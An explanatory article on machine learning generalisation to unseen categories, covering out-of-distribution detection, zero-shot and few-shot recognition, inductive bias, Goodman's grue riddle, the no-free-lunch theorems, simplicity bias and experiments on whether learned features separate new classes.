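# Generalisation to Unseen Categories and the Role of Inductive Bias

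## Categories, training data and what counts as unseen

Generalisation to unseen categories is the ability of a machine learning system to deal correctly with kinds of things that were not in its training data. A category, or class, is a set of things that count as the same kind for some purpose, such as tulips, spam emails, or rows of shapes that all have the same colour. Systems that do well on new examples of familiar categories often do much worse when the category is new, and researchers disagree about why. Some attribute the failure to the way engineers build and train the systems, while others suspect a more fundamental cause. The dispute is hard to follow or settle without first specifying what the systems do and what counts as dealing correctly with a new category.

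### How a classifier works

An image classifier is the simplest case. Suppose an engineer collects photographs of horses and cows as training data, labels each one correctly, and adjusts a neural network's weights (the numbers inside it) until its answers match the labels. The engineer sets aside other photographs, the test data, to measure how well the network does on pictures not used in training.

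Heyden, Ullah and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, write such a network as f(x) = Wφ(x). The feature extractor φ turns a picture x into a list of numbers, called its features or representation. W is a table with one row of weights for each category in the training data. To score a category, the network multiplies each weight in that category's row by the matching feature and adds up the products. Its answer is the category with the highest score. Most classifiers also pass the scores through the softmax function, which turns them into positive numbers that add up to one. The horse-and-cow network has only two rows, so its confidence in "horse" and its confidence in "cow" add up to one whatever the picture shows.

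Test accuracy predicts how well the network will do in use only if the pictures in use resemble the test pictures. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that training and test examples are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Data from any other distribution are out-of-distribution, or OOD. In practice the assumption often fails, and it can fail in two ways.

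### Covariate shift and semantic shift

Under covariate shift, the categories stay the same but the inputs look different. For example, a network trained on photographs of horses in daylight might receive a photograph of a horse in a snowstorm, or a cartoon of one. Under semantic shift, the data contain a category that was absent from training, as when a network trained on horses and cows receives a zebra. The two shifts often occur together. In *Test-Time Generalized Category Discovery*, Mishra, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) imagine a driving system trained on the streets of New York and then used on mountain highways in Alberta, where familiar cars appear through snow glare and there are moose on the road.

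Formal definitions of semantic shift differ. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that combine vision and language, defines it by two label sets that share no members, so that every test category had probability zero in training. Most real cases don't meet this definition, because a farm camera that films zebras will still film horses. Wang, Vaze and Han (2024), in *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, describe semantic shift as a change in the probability of a label given an input while the distribution of inputs stays the same. Yang and colleagues point out that a shift in the labels also shifts the inputs, which fits the zebra example better because a new animal brings new pictures. The looser usage, in which at least some test categories are missing from the training data, covers all the cases that matter here.

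Whether a category is unseen depends on the training set. Wang and colleagues treat the thousand categories of ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled photographs, as seen, and take their unseen categories from a non-overlapping part of a larger ImageNet collection. It is far harder to say what remains unseen for a model trained on much of the web. The labels matter too. If the engineer had sorted the photographs into "hoofed animals" and "birds", the zebra would be an odd-looking member of an existing category, and the shift would be covariate.

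### What generalising to the zebra can mean

The phrase "generalising to an unseen category" can refer to at least five tasks, which differ in what the system receives and what counts as success.

| Task | What the system receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing that the zebra is new (novelty detection, open-set recognition, OOD detection) | Labelled horses and cows, nothing about zebras | It flags the zebra as unknown |
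| Naming the zebra from a description (zero-shot recognition) | Labelled horses and cows, plus a name or text describing zebras | It answers "zebra" to pictures of zebras |
| Learning the zebra from examples (few-shot learning) | One or a handful of labelled zebra pictures | It labels further zebras correctly |
| Grouping zebras (category discovery) | A mixed set of unlabelled pictures, some of them zebras | The zebras end up in a group of their own, with or without a name |
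| Applying a known relation to zebras | Pairs of horses and cows with the labels "same animal" and "different animal" | It answers "same" to two zebras and "different" to a zebra and a horse |

Detecting that a picture belongs to a new category is the least demanding task involving unseen categories, but it can still fail badly. Yang and colleagues distinguish the several names used for it. Novelty detection only has to separate known categories from new ones, while open-set recognition must also classify the known categories correctly. Researchers usually give each picture a familiarity score and report the AUROC, the chance that a random picture from a known category scores as more familiar than a random picture from a new one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

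Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by how far their features lay from those of the training categories. The AUROC was 0.537. The features of dogs and cats largely overlapped because the training task had not required the network to tell them apart. Similarly, stripes don't help separate horses from cows, so training a network only on that distinction does not require it to develop a feature for stripes.

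One way to handle unseen categories is to add a category for "anything else". Li and colleagues tried this with a network for keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra category. The network correctly assigned bottles and cans, which resemble cups, to the extra category, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

To name a zebra from a description, a system needs a way to relate words to features. Heyden and colleagues use the text half of CLIP, a model trained to match images to their captions. CLIP turns the description of each known category into a vector, and the researchers fit a linear map from these vectors to the rows of W. They then apply the map to the description of a new category and add the resulting row to W. This requires no pictures of the new category and no retraining. On a benchmark of animals, they tried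 the method on eleven classifiers, and most reached between 60% and 80% accuracy on the unseen animals. On a benchmark of bird species, where the distinctions are finer, the range was 22% to 36%.

Those figures come from tests in which only unseen categories were possible answers. When the known animals were also possible answers, accuracy on the unseen ones was 46.2%, so the result depends a good deal on which answers the test allows. The unseen animals were missing from the classifier's list of known categories, but they very probably appeared in the huge collection of captioned images that CLIP had learned from.

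Labelled examples make the task easier. In weight imprinting, the engineer averages the features of a few zebra pictures and uses the average as the zebra's row. Heyden and colleagues found that their text-only method was about as accurate as imprinting with two labelled pictures per category. Imprinting's accuracy rose steeply up to about five pictures and then levelled off, which they attributed to the limits of the features.

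In category discovery, a system has to group pictures of new categories without being told which pictures belong to them or that the categories exist. Mishra and colleagues compare this with other ways a self-driving car might handle an unfamiliar object, such as a moose on the highway. Methods that only adapt to new conditions assign the moose to a known category without flagging it, and open-set methods reject it as an outlier. Earlier discovery methods do group the moose together, but they need labelled pictures of the known categories. In Mishra and colleagues' setting, the system has only the names of the known categories and a stream of unlabelled pictures. However, in their main comparison, every method is given the number of new categories to look for, which a car on the road would not have.

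The task with relations differs from all of these because it does not require knowing what a zebra is. A network could judge two zebras "the same" without being able to name, flag or group them, if it had learned sameness and not just what pairs of horses and pairs of cows look like.

### Why a wrong answer may say nothing about the features

The horse-and-cow network cannot answer "zebra" because its table has no row for zebras, even if its features separate zebras from horses perfectly. *Generalization in neural networks* (Rohlfs, 2022) makes the same point about all tasks with new output categories, where no prediction is possible until someone reconfigures the model. The network's wrong answer for a zebra is due to the missing category, so it cannot be used to judge whether the features are excellent or useless.

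A linear probe tests whether a network's features separate categories it was not trained on. The feature extractor produces a list of numbers for any picture, so a researcher can freeze it, collect labelled pictures of a new category such as zebras, and fit a new linear classifier to the features. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), a study of marine plankton, applied such probes to two datasets that had played no part in training the network, and did not restrict them to the categories of the original data. The features transferred well to both datasets, though less well to the one from a different region. Because a probe is given labels for the new categories, it does not show whether the network would have used the differences between them by itself.

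Psychologists who study infants and animals have long distinguished competence, which is what a subject knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), Firestone applied this distinction to machines and argued that constraints on how a system responds can hide what it knows. One example is patterns of visual noise that image classifiers confidently label "crossword puzzle" or "bagel". People find the patterns meaningless and would never describe them that way. But when Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the classifier's own labels, they agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

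Many current systems have no fixed list of categories. Multimodal language models, which take in pictures and reply in free text, can answer "zebra" without being given it as an option. This makes scoring harder, because the tester has to match free text to a list of categories. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, relabelled the test pictures for 625 ImageNet categories and found that the models' accuracy rose by up to 10.8 percentage points. For half of the models they compared, letting the model describe the picture freely and then finding the nearest category name worked better than supplying the list in advance. They conclude that much of the reported weakness of these models came from faulty labels and test procedures. These were familiar categories, but nothing suggests that tests on unfamiliar ones are less prone to such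 faults.

### Design, or something more fundamental

Some real failures remain after accounting for the fixed list and the scoring, and design may cause them. Engineers choose an architecture, a training objective and training data. These choices give the learner its inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the training data equally well. If design causes a failure, changing one of these choices while holding the rest fixed should reduce it. Firestone reports one such case. Networks trained on ordinary photographs tended to classify a cat with the skin texture of an elephant as an elephant. When Geirhos and colleagues trained networks on pictures whose textures gave no clue to the category, the networks classified such images by shape instead.

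The other answer is that the cause is more fundamental, and this can mean three different things.

Failure on an unseen category can be due to missing information, meaning that what the learner has received does not determine the right answer and any learner would have to guess. Pictures of horses and cows, for example, do not contain the word "zebra" or show whether the person writing the labels would count a zebra as a kind of horse. The best evidence for this diagnosis is a pair of possible worlds in which the learner receives the same information but the right answer differs. It would also help to show that people do no better with exactly the same information. That is hard to arrange, because an adult who sees a zebra for the first time has already seen tigers, striped shirts and many other animals, while a network trained only on horses and cows has not. If supplying a description or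 one example removes the failure, missing information was at least part of the cause.

It can also mean that no network of a given type can produce the right answer, whatever its weights, or that a given way of fitting the weights can never find it. A proof is the strongest evidence for such a limit, but it applies only to the class it covers. Heyden and colleagues give a small proof of this kind. Their linear map ignores any part of a new description that points in a direction absent from the descriptions of the known categories, and they show that every linear map estimated from the known categories alone does the same. If the known categories are only horses and cows, their formula makes the zebra's row a weighted sum of the horse and cow rows, so stripes could affect the zebra score only through those two rows. They leave the question of whether richer maps would do better to future work.

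Without a proof, the claim that a type of network cannot learn a task rests on repeated failure, and one success can overturn it. Kim and colleagues trained nine convolutional networks, then the standard design for vision, to judge whether two shapes were the same. All nine stayed at or near chance, although they easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another. Kim and colleagues inferred a "fundamental inability" of feedforward networks, in which signals run only from input to output. Firestone, who discusses the experiment, agreed that the difference from people was deep. A year later, Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2021) argued in *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines*, based on a case study in visual reasoning, that feedback connections might not be necessary.

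Li and colleagues call errors "irreducible" when no detection method can remove them once a network's features are fixed. They found that such errors still became less common, though slowly, as models grew larger and their training broader. They deny that detecting new categories is "fundamentally difficult" in itself.

Finally, "more fundamental" can mean a limit of learning or of machines as such, so that no artificial system, whatever its design or training, could form a really new category. Experiments can hardly establish this, because each one tests particular systems, and the failure of every design so far is weak evidence about untried designs. Anyone who makes the claim has to argue from what learning is, or from what machines are, and explain why people are exempt. A single machine that formed a new category, under conditions that ruled out prior exposure and hints from the tester,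 would refute the claim.

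## Inductive bias and why data alone cannot settle new cases

Suppose that in the photographs of horses and cows, every cow has horns and every horse has a mane. Two rules then fit every picture. One labels any horned animal a cow and everything else a horse, and the other labels any maned animal a horse and everything else a cow. A pig has neither horns nor a mane, so the rules label it differently, and the photographs cannot show which is right. A learner that gives an answer must favour one rule for a reason that does not come from the photographs.

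That other reason is the learner's inductive bias. Tom Mitchell's 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, defined bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from strict consistency with the training examples. *Evaluation and Selection of Biases in Machine Learning* (Gordon and desJardins, 1995) starts from this definition. The word does not imply prejudice or error. A program that picks the shortest rule that fits the examples has a bias, and so does one that copies the label of the most similar known example.

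### Goodman's riddle

More examples do not remove the difficulty. The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed this in the 1950s with the invented colour word "grue", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* entry explains through a gemologist who has found every emerald so far to be green. A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before some future time t, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before t. Every emerald the gemologist has examined is therefore both green and grue. The hypotheses that all emeralds are green and that all emeralds are grue fit these observations equally well, but the first implies that an emerald first examined after t will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

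Goodman argued that "grue" cannot be dismissed as artificial just because its definition mentions a time. He introduced a second word, "bleen", for things that are blue if examined before t and green otherwise. For someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", "green" is the word whose definition mentions a time, since it means grue if examined before t and bleen otherwise. Each vocabulary can be defined from the other in exactly the same way, so nothing in their grammar or logic shows which one is fit for prediction.

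Goodman's solution was that people prefer "green" because it is better entrenched, having been used in many more past predictions. This describes how people choose but does not prove that their choice will succeed. In Mitchell's terms, entrenchment is a bias. A word for a new category has no record of use, but in Goodman's account it can inherit some entrenchment from a word it derives from.

### The no-free-lunch theorem

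Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, expressed the same difficulty as a theorem about learning algorithms. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, there are as many possible truths for which the first has lower error on inputs outside the training set as there are for which the second does, when each answer is counted as either right or wrong. This holds even when comparing cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, with "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst.

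Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, give the example of predicting whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes-or-no features, or bits: whether it is hot, whether it is brightly coloured and whether it reeks. These features allow eight kinds of bowl. Each kind is either tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty, called the Boolean functions of three bits.

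Suppose the training data cover six of the eight kinds of bowl, leaving out the two that are both hot and bright. Among these six, the bowls that reek are not tasty and the others are. Four of the 256 functions fit all six observations, one for each way of labelling the two missing kinds. The table compares a learner that extends the pattern to the missing kinds with one that reverses it.

| Truth about the two unseen bowls | Error when the learner extends the pattern | Error when the learner reverses it |
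|---|---|---|
| Odourless one tasty, reeking one not | 0% | 100% |
| Both tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Neither tasty | 50% | 50% |
| Odourless one not tasty, reeking one tasty | 100% | 0% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

Any other learner must also choose one of these four labellings, so it averages 50% as well. The six known labels could have come out in 64 ways, each leaving four completions, so the average over all 256 functions is still 50%. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels and m inputs seen, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. At any unseen input, exactly kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of them assign each label, a fraction 1/k. For the oatmeal, four functions fit the data, and two of them assign each label.

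Wolpert's theorem depends on several assumptions, one of which is that error is measured only on inputs absent from training. Most learning theory also includes inputs that recur from training. Wolpert's choice suits unseen categories, because if the training set contained no zebra pictures, every zebra picture is a new input.

Right-or-wrong scoring matters too. Wolpert (1995) noted in a working paper that for other measures, such as squared error, some algorithms have an advantage before any data arrive. If "tasty" is 1 and "not tasty" is 0, a learner that always answers 0.5 has a squared error of 0.25 on every bowl, while one that always answers 0 or 1 averages 0.5. The first learner has a lower average error because it hedges, even though it has learned nothing about oatmeal.

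The theorem also treats a learner as a fixed function from training data to predictions, with no other input. Finally, the average gives every possible truth the same weight.

### Whether a general learner is possible

The theorem treats all 256 functions as equally likely, which makes each unseen bowl a coin toss whatever the other six were like. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an earlier analysis by Rao and colleagues, who described this assumption as the definition of a random universe in which learning is impossible. Under it, the theorem shows only that all algorithms do equally badly where there is nothing to learn. People often read the theorem as proof that no general-purpose learner can exist and that every problem needs its own specially designed method, but that inference depends on the equal weights.

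Wolpert anticipated the objection. He argued that unequal weights could favour either algorithm, and that as many sets of weights favour one as the other, so anyone who relies on a particular algorithm has to show that the real weights suit it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this only moves the assumption up a level, because it treats all sets of weights as equally likely. They also question whether it makes sense to assign probabilities to possible truths about the world in this way, and they place the burden of proof on Wolpert. In any case, an unsupported assumption of equal likelihood cannot establish that general learners are impossible.

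A weaker claim, which needs no such assumption, is that any algorithm that works from data alone does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. For example, if the smell pattern is reversed for the two hot, bright bowls, the learner that extends the pattern gets both wrong and the perverse learner gets both right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald add that many standard methods use both data and a model, which is a set of candidate rules that the user supplies for the problem at hand. Learning theory can then guarantee that the method does about as well as that model allows. The method is still biased, but the user has chosen the bias openly and can defend it case by case.

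The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a related limit in 1963, and *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) restates it for programs that predict a sequence of zeros and ones. For any such program, one can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program on the digits so far and adding a digit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence follows a computable pattern, yet the predictor never gives the correct next digit a better than even chance. Another predictor with the right program built in would predict every digit. The proof makes no assumption about which sequences are likely, and it applies to every computable predictor, whatever its architecture or training.

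Putnam's argument therefore limits learning itself, at least for learners that a computer could run. But the sequence that defeats a given predictor is constructed specifically to defeat it, and nothing suggests that zebras or new species of plankton are like that. These proofs rule out a general learner that succeeds on every possible problem, but they leave open one that succeeds on most of the problems people actually have.

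### Simplicity as a general bias

In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue that a bias towards simple patterns suits a wide range of real problems. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million zeros have low complexity because a short program can print them. But fewer than one in 500,000 strings of a given length can be produced by a program at least 20 bits shorter than the string itself. Because Wolpert's theorem weights all possibilities equally, almost all of the weight falls on patternless data.

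To show that real data differ from random data, Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress the labels of datasets. If a network gives the correct label a high probability, recording that label takes very few extra bits. They added those bits to the size of the compressed network and the code to run it. For standard image datasets and most of the tabular datasets they tested, the total was far smaller than a plain list of the labels, which would almost never happen with random labels.

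The researchers then tested whether networks share the preference for simple patterns, starting with networks applied to data they were not designed for. They took tables of data, such as records for predicting airline delays, and turned each row into an image in which every pixel held one column's value. Convolutional networks, which are designed to exploit the spatial layout of images, still learned to predict the labels well, even though the layout of these images was meaningless. The researchers also calculated an upper limit on each network's error from its training error, the simplicity of its learned solution and the number of training examples. This limit was close to the actual error on test data.

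Language models gave more direct evidence. The researchers generated number sequences from short arithmetic expressions, such as (2 + i) × i, which yields 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it, and the bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. GPT-3 could have learned this bias from its training text, so the researchers also generated sequences of zeros and ones with copies of GPT-2, an earlier model, whose weights were still random. These copies also produced repetitive sequences far more often than chance would predict, and training strengthened the tendency.

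The experiments are good evidence against the idea that each kind of data needs its own learner. They are weaker evidence about unseen categories, because the compression and table experiments tested networks on categories they had trained on. Goldblum and colleagues separate the question of whether a learner can handle many problems from that of why a trained model fails on out-of-distribution inputs. A preference for simple rules may also lead to errors on new categories. For example, the rule "horned animals are cows and everything else is a horse" is simple, but it classifies a zebra as a horse.

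A deeper objection is that simplicity depends on the language of description, much as the naturalness of "green" depends on the vocabulary. Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the numbers 0 to 18, where arithmetic wraps around at 19. A function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Most people would guess that it sends every number to itself, including 0. But x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 fits the same three observations and sends 0 to 9. The first function is simpler in ordinary notation, but the cubic would be shorter in a notation that had a single symbol for it. Whichever answers one prefers, one can devise a code that gives them the shortest descriptions, so the rule "prefer the simplest" does not favour any answer until a language is chosen.

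The objection does not invalidate the experiments. Goldblum and colleagues measured complexity in ordinary arithmetic and code, and found that real datasets and neural networks both tend toward simplicity by that measure. This match can explain why the networks succeed even if no absolute standard of simplicity exists, but it cannot guarantee that the next problem will fit the pattern.

Ebtekar and colleagues try to avoid an absolute standard by proposing a bias towards programs that are short for a learner that can use all the information it already has, such as its own code and whatever it can look up. They prove that another predictor can beat this ideal learner only to the extent that that predictor's code already contains information about the data. No computer can run the ideal learner, so it serves only as a standard for comparison. They also show that the counting argument applies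 to biases learned from earlier problems, so a learner that acquires its bias still needs one to start with.

### Where a network's bias comes from

Part of a neural network's bias comes from its architecture. A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in a picture, so a horse's head produces the same response, only shifted, wherever it appears. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, may also steer training towards some solutions over others. Researchers often attribute large networks' ability to generalise to the optimiser, but Goldblum and colleagues attribute it mostly to the architecture. They cite experiments in which networks generalised well after training without the usual random sampling of examples, and even without gradient descent, the usual method of following the slope of the error.

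The training objective can also add a bias. Weight decay, for example, penalises large weights and so favours smoother solutions. The choice of data has a similar effect in practice. Networks came to classify by shape after Geirhos and colleagues made texture uninformative in the training data. Under Mitchell's definition, new training examples are evidence, not bias. But when engineers pretrain a network on one dataset and adapt it to another, the features learned from the first act as a bias because they influence how the network generalises from the second.

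Biases also differ in strength. A hard bias excludes some rules altogether. In *Acquisition of Appropriate Bias for Inductive Concept Learning*, Utgoff and Mitchell (1982) warned that a program that can express concepts only in a fixed language may be unable to describe a new concept, and therefore unable to learn it. They proposed letting the program extend its language. The linear map of Heyden and colleagues has a hard bias because it ignores any new direction in a description. A soft bias leaves every rule available but makes some easier to reach.

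Goldblum and colleagues recommend flexible models with soft biases. In one experiment, they combined a small convolutional network, which did better on small image collections, with a large transformer, which did better on a big one. A penalty favoured the small network unless the data justified relying on the large one. The combination did well on both kinds of collection, so nobody had to choose between the networks. Ebtekar and colleagues note that computer vision has moved in the same direction. Convolutional networks replaced hand-designed features, and were then largely replaced by architectures with even less built-in structure.

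Glowacki (2026), in *Softly Induced Functional Simplicity*, tested a soft bias on categories absent from training. The task used jets, the sprays of particles produced by particle collisions. Glowacki trained transformers to tell jets that began with a gluon from jets that began with a W boson. For some of the networks, the training objective included a penalty for changing their answer when the jet's particles underwent a Lorentz boost, the transformation that describes how things look to a moving observer. The laws of physics are the same for all such observers, but detectors distort this symmetry, which is a reason to encourage it without enforcing it.

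The penalty made almost no difference on the original task, where accuracy was 94.0% with it and 94.2% without. Glowacki then replaced the W bosons with particles the networks had never trained on and measured how well their scores separated these from gluons. For Z bosons, which behave much like W bosons, the AUROC was 0.943 with the penalty and 0.936 without, a gap no larger than the variation between training runs. For top quarks, which behave quite differently, the AUROC was 0.532 with the penalty and 0.418 without.

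The penalty thus stopped the networks from ranking top quarks the wrong way round, but left them barely better than guessing. This is not surprising, because the symmetry constrains how any jet should look from different viewpoints but does not specify what distinguishes a top quark from a gluon. A bias helps with an unseen category only as far as it favours the distinctions that matter for that category.

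### Measuring a learner's bias

Engineers can infer some biases from a network's design, but they have to test its behaviour to find others. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022), in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, adapted a method from psychology to test for two of these. One is feature-level bias, a tendency to learn some features more readily than others, such as shape before colour. The other concerns how a learner uses the features it has learned. A rule-based learner relies on as few features as the examples require, while an exemplar-based learner compares a new item with remembered examples on all features.

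One illustration uses coloured shapes with the made-up names "dax" and "fep". Green things are daxes and purple things are feps, whatever their shape, but the learner is not told this. It trains on one of three sets of examples and then has to name a green circle.

| Condition | Training examples | Rule-based answer | Exemplar-based answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | Green diamond is a dax, purple circle is a fep | Either, depending on which feature it prefers | Either, depending on which feature it prefers |
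| Zero shot | Green diamond is a dax, purple diamond is a fep | Dax | Dax |
| Partial exposure | Green diamond is a dax, purple diamond and purple circle are feps | Dax | Undecided |

"Zero shot" here means that the learner has never seen a circle, not that it works from a description. Partial exposure separates rule-based learners from exemplar-based ones. Diamonds now appear under both names, so a rule-based learner can conclude that shape is irrelevant and classify by colour. An exemplar-based learner faces a tie, because the green circle resembles the dax in colour and a fep in shape, and the purple diamond does not break it.

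Dasgupta and colleagues measure feature-level bias by how far accuracy under cue conflict departs from 50%. They measure exemplar bias by subtracting accuracy under partial exposure from accuracy in the zero-shot condition. A simple test with points on a plane gave the order one would expect if this measure works. A linear classifier, which can only draw a straight boundary, had no exemplar bias, small neural networks fell in between, and a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts from similarity to known points, had a large bias.

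The effect was larger with real text. The researchers trained a small recurrent network, which reads one word at a time, to judge whether film reviews were positive, and used the presence of the word "film" as the irrelevant feature. When no training review contained the word, the network classified reviews containing it with 84% accuracy. When all the training reviews containing the word had the same verdict, accuracy on reviews containing it with the opposite verdict fell to 30.1%. Under cue conflict it was 19.7%, so the word was also easier for the network to learn than the sentiment.

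Image networks behaved similarly on photographs of celebrities. In one test, a network had to label people as male or not, and the researchers measured its accuracy on blond men, who were missing from the training data. Accuracy was about 75% when the training data also left out blond women. Including them lowered accuracy to about 60%, even though their pictures were correctly labelled and fitted the right rule. Other training sets with the same overall correlation between sex and hair colour did not have this effect, so the cause was the particular combinations of the two in the data.

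Across six pairs of facial features, the networks showed an exemplar bias even when neither feature was easier to learn, and the bias was no weaker in larger networks. The labels in these tests were familiar, and only the combinations of features were new. The results still bear on unseen categories, because a learner that bases its answers on every feature of its examples will struggle with a new item that shares only the relevant one.

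The experiments covered small networks, a recurrent network and convolutional image classifiers, so they do not establish how large pretrained transformers behave. Pretraining on varied data could weaken the exemplar bias by showing that features such as shape and colour vary independently, or strengthen it by supplying more examples to compare with. The protocol is hard to apply to such models because it requires control over which combinations they have seen. A tester can put made-up categories in a prompt, but this measures how the model uses the prompt, not how its original training shaped it.

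### Why people need a bias too

People also have measurable biases. As Dasgupta and colleagues note, people tend to extend a new name to things of the same shape rather than the same colour, and psychologists have found that people use both rule-based and exemplar-based generalisation. The no-free-lunch theorem may not apply to people, however, because it covers only fixed procedures that turn data into conclusions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that it does not apply to informal reasoning, which may include everyday human thought.

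The counting behind the theorem, however, does not depend on how anyone arrives at a guess. Any answer about either of the two unseen bowls of oatmeal is right in two of the four completions and wrong in the other two. Someone who has eaten oatmeal will guess that the reeking bowl tastes bad and will probably be right, but that guess relies on knowledge that did not come from the six bowls in the training data, which is a bias by Mitchell's definition.

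People and machines therefore both need an inductive bias to generalise. If a person does better than a network on a new category, the difference must come from which biases each has and what each had learned before the test.

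## Whether learned features separate classes the network never saw

To recognise a new class, an image classifier relies mostly on features it has already learned. If its features for zebra pictures lie close together and away from those for other animals, it can learn the class from a few labelled examples. But training only favours features that separate the training classes, and these may not separate new ones.

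*A separability-based approach to quantifying generalization* (Dyballa, Gerritz and Zucker, 2024) illustrates the problem with a network trained to tell stags from polar bears. In the training pictures, the stags stand among foliage and the polar bears on snow, so the network can classify every picture correctly from the background alone. If it does, its features will mix up reindeer and grizzly bears, which appear against similar backgrounds. A network with features for antlers, claws and hooves could separate reindeer from grizzlies against any background. Both networks would be equally accurate on stags and polar bears, so their accuracy can't be used to tell which features they have learned. The features a network learns depend on its inductive bias and on how varied its training pictures are.

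Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Classifier Features Transfer to Downstream*, mathematically analysed a very simple case, a two-layer network after one training step. With two training classes, that step makes the features respond mainly to one direction, β, which runs from the average picture of one class to the average picture of the other. For an unseen class with average picture μ, the product β·μ measures how far the class lies along β, and its sign gives the side. The larger the product's magnitude, the more tightly the class's features cluster. Training moves two unseen classes apart if their products have opposite signs and closer together if the signs match. Pictures that differ only in ways unrelated to β are no easier to tell apart than they were with random weights.

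If foliage is the main difference between the images of stags and polar bears, training on them makes a reindeer and a grizzly in a forest harder to separate, because the network groups both with the stags. Yoo and colleagues' theory covers only one training step, but their experiments on photographs of cars, birds and shop products agree with it. Unseen classes usually clustered better when the training classes came from the same domain. Adding related training classes helped, but adding unrelated ones did not.

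### Five kinds of flower

Dyballa and colleagues measured the effect in six networks already trained on ImageNet-1K, ranging from a standard vision transformer (ViT) to a purely convolutional design. They fine-tuned each network, continuing its training on the narrower task of recognising fifteen classes from CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs. This training ran for 500 passes through the pictures. They withheld five other classes: sunflowers, tulips, orchids, poppies and roses. They chose flowers because they found no flower species among the ImageNet-1K classes. But ImageNet-1K has classes for daisies and the yellow lady's slipper, which is an orchid, so the flowers were not completely new to the networks.

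After fine-tuning, the networks classified 92% to 97% of new pictures from the fifteen classes correctly. The researchers then ran the flower pictures through each network and collected the features. The K-means algorithm divided the pictures into five compact groups without using labels. The clustering score is the normalised mutual information between these groups and the true classes. It is 0 if knowing a picture's group gives no information about its class, and 1 if the groups match the classes exactly. The researchers also trained linear probes on 500 labelled flower pictures and tested them on 360 others. They repeated all this for the fifteen trained classes and for a second dataset, where the task was to identify the calligrapher who had drawn a Chinese character. That dataset also had fifteen classes for training and five withheld.

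| Score at the best layer, lowest to highest of six networks | Photographs, trained classes | Photographs, unseen flowers | Calligraphy, trained classes | Calligraphy, unseen artists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering score | 0.71–0.84 | 0.04–0.26 | 0.80–0.97 | 0.50–0.78 |
| Linear probe accuracy | 0.92–0.96 | 0.67–0.90 | 0.95–0.99 | 0.93–0.97 |

High accuracy on the trained classes did not guarantee useful features for the flowers. The Swin network reached 95% on the trained classes, but its clustering score on flowers was only 0.04. PoolFormer was slightly less accurate, at 93%, but scored 0.22.

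The comparison between trained and unseen classes is not quite fair, because there are fifteen trained classes and only five unseen ones. Chance agreement raises the clustering score slightly more when there are more groups, which helps the trained classes. The probes favour the flowers instead, since guessing is right one time in five for them but only one time in fifteen for the trained classes. The flowers also resemble one another more than most CIFAR-100 classes do. A cleaner test would compare them with sets of five equally similar trained classes. Still, the number of classes cannot explain most of the clustering gap, because the calligraphy data had the same split and a much smaller gap.

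A third measure, the share of each picture's nearest neighbours that belong to the same class, shows how much such details matter. The flowers scored higher than the trained classes (0.24 to 0.36 against 0.13 to 0.20), but chance alone would give about 0.20 for five classes and 0.07 for fifteen. The trained classes' low scores are also hard to reconcile with their high clustering scores, so this measure is more useful for comparing layers of one network than for comparing trained with unseen classes.

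A linear probe on ViT's features named the right flower 90% of the time, so the features must have contained most of the information needed to tell a tulip from a poppy. Yet their clustering score on flowers was only 0.26, so other differences between the pictures, perhaps in colour or background, must have had more influence on the distances between them. K-means relies on those distances, while a probe can use its labels to find the directions that distinguish the flowers and ignore the rest.

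Missing information therefore explains part of the failure. Unlabelled flower pictures don't show that the right grouping is by species rather than colour, and a person who knew nothing about flowers might well choose colour. The labels supply that information, but 500 labels, or about 100 per flower if the classes were balanced, is much more than a handful. Swin's probe reached only 67% with the same labels, so its features were worse, and in its case the cause lies in the network or its training.

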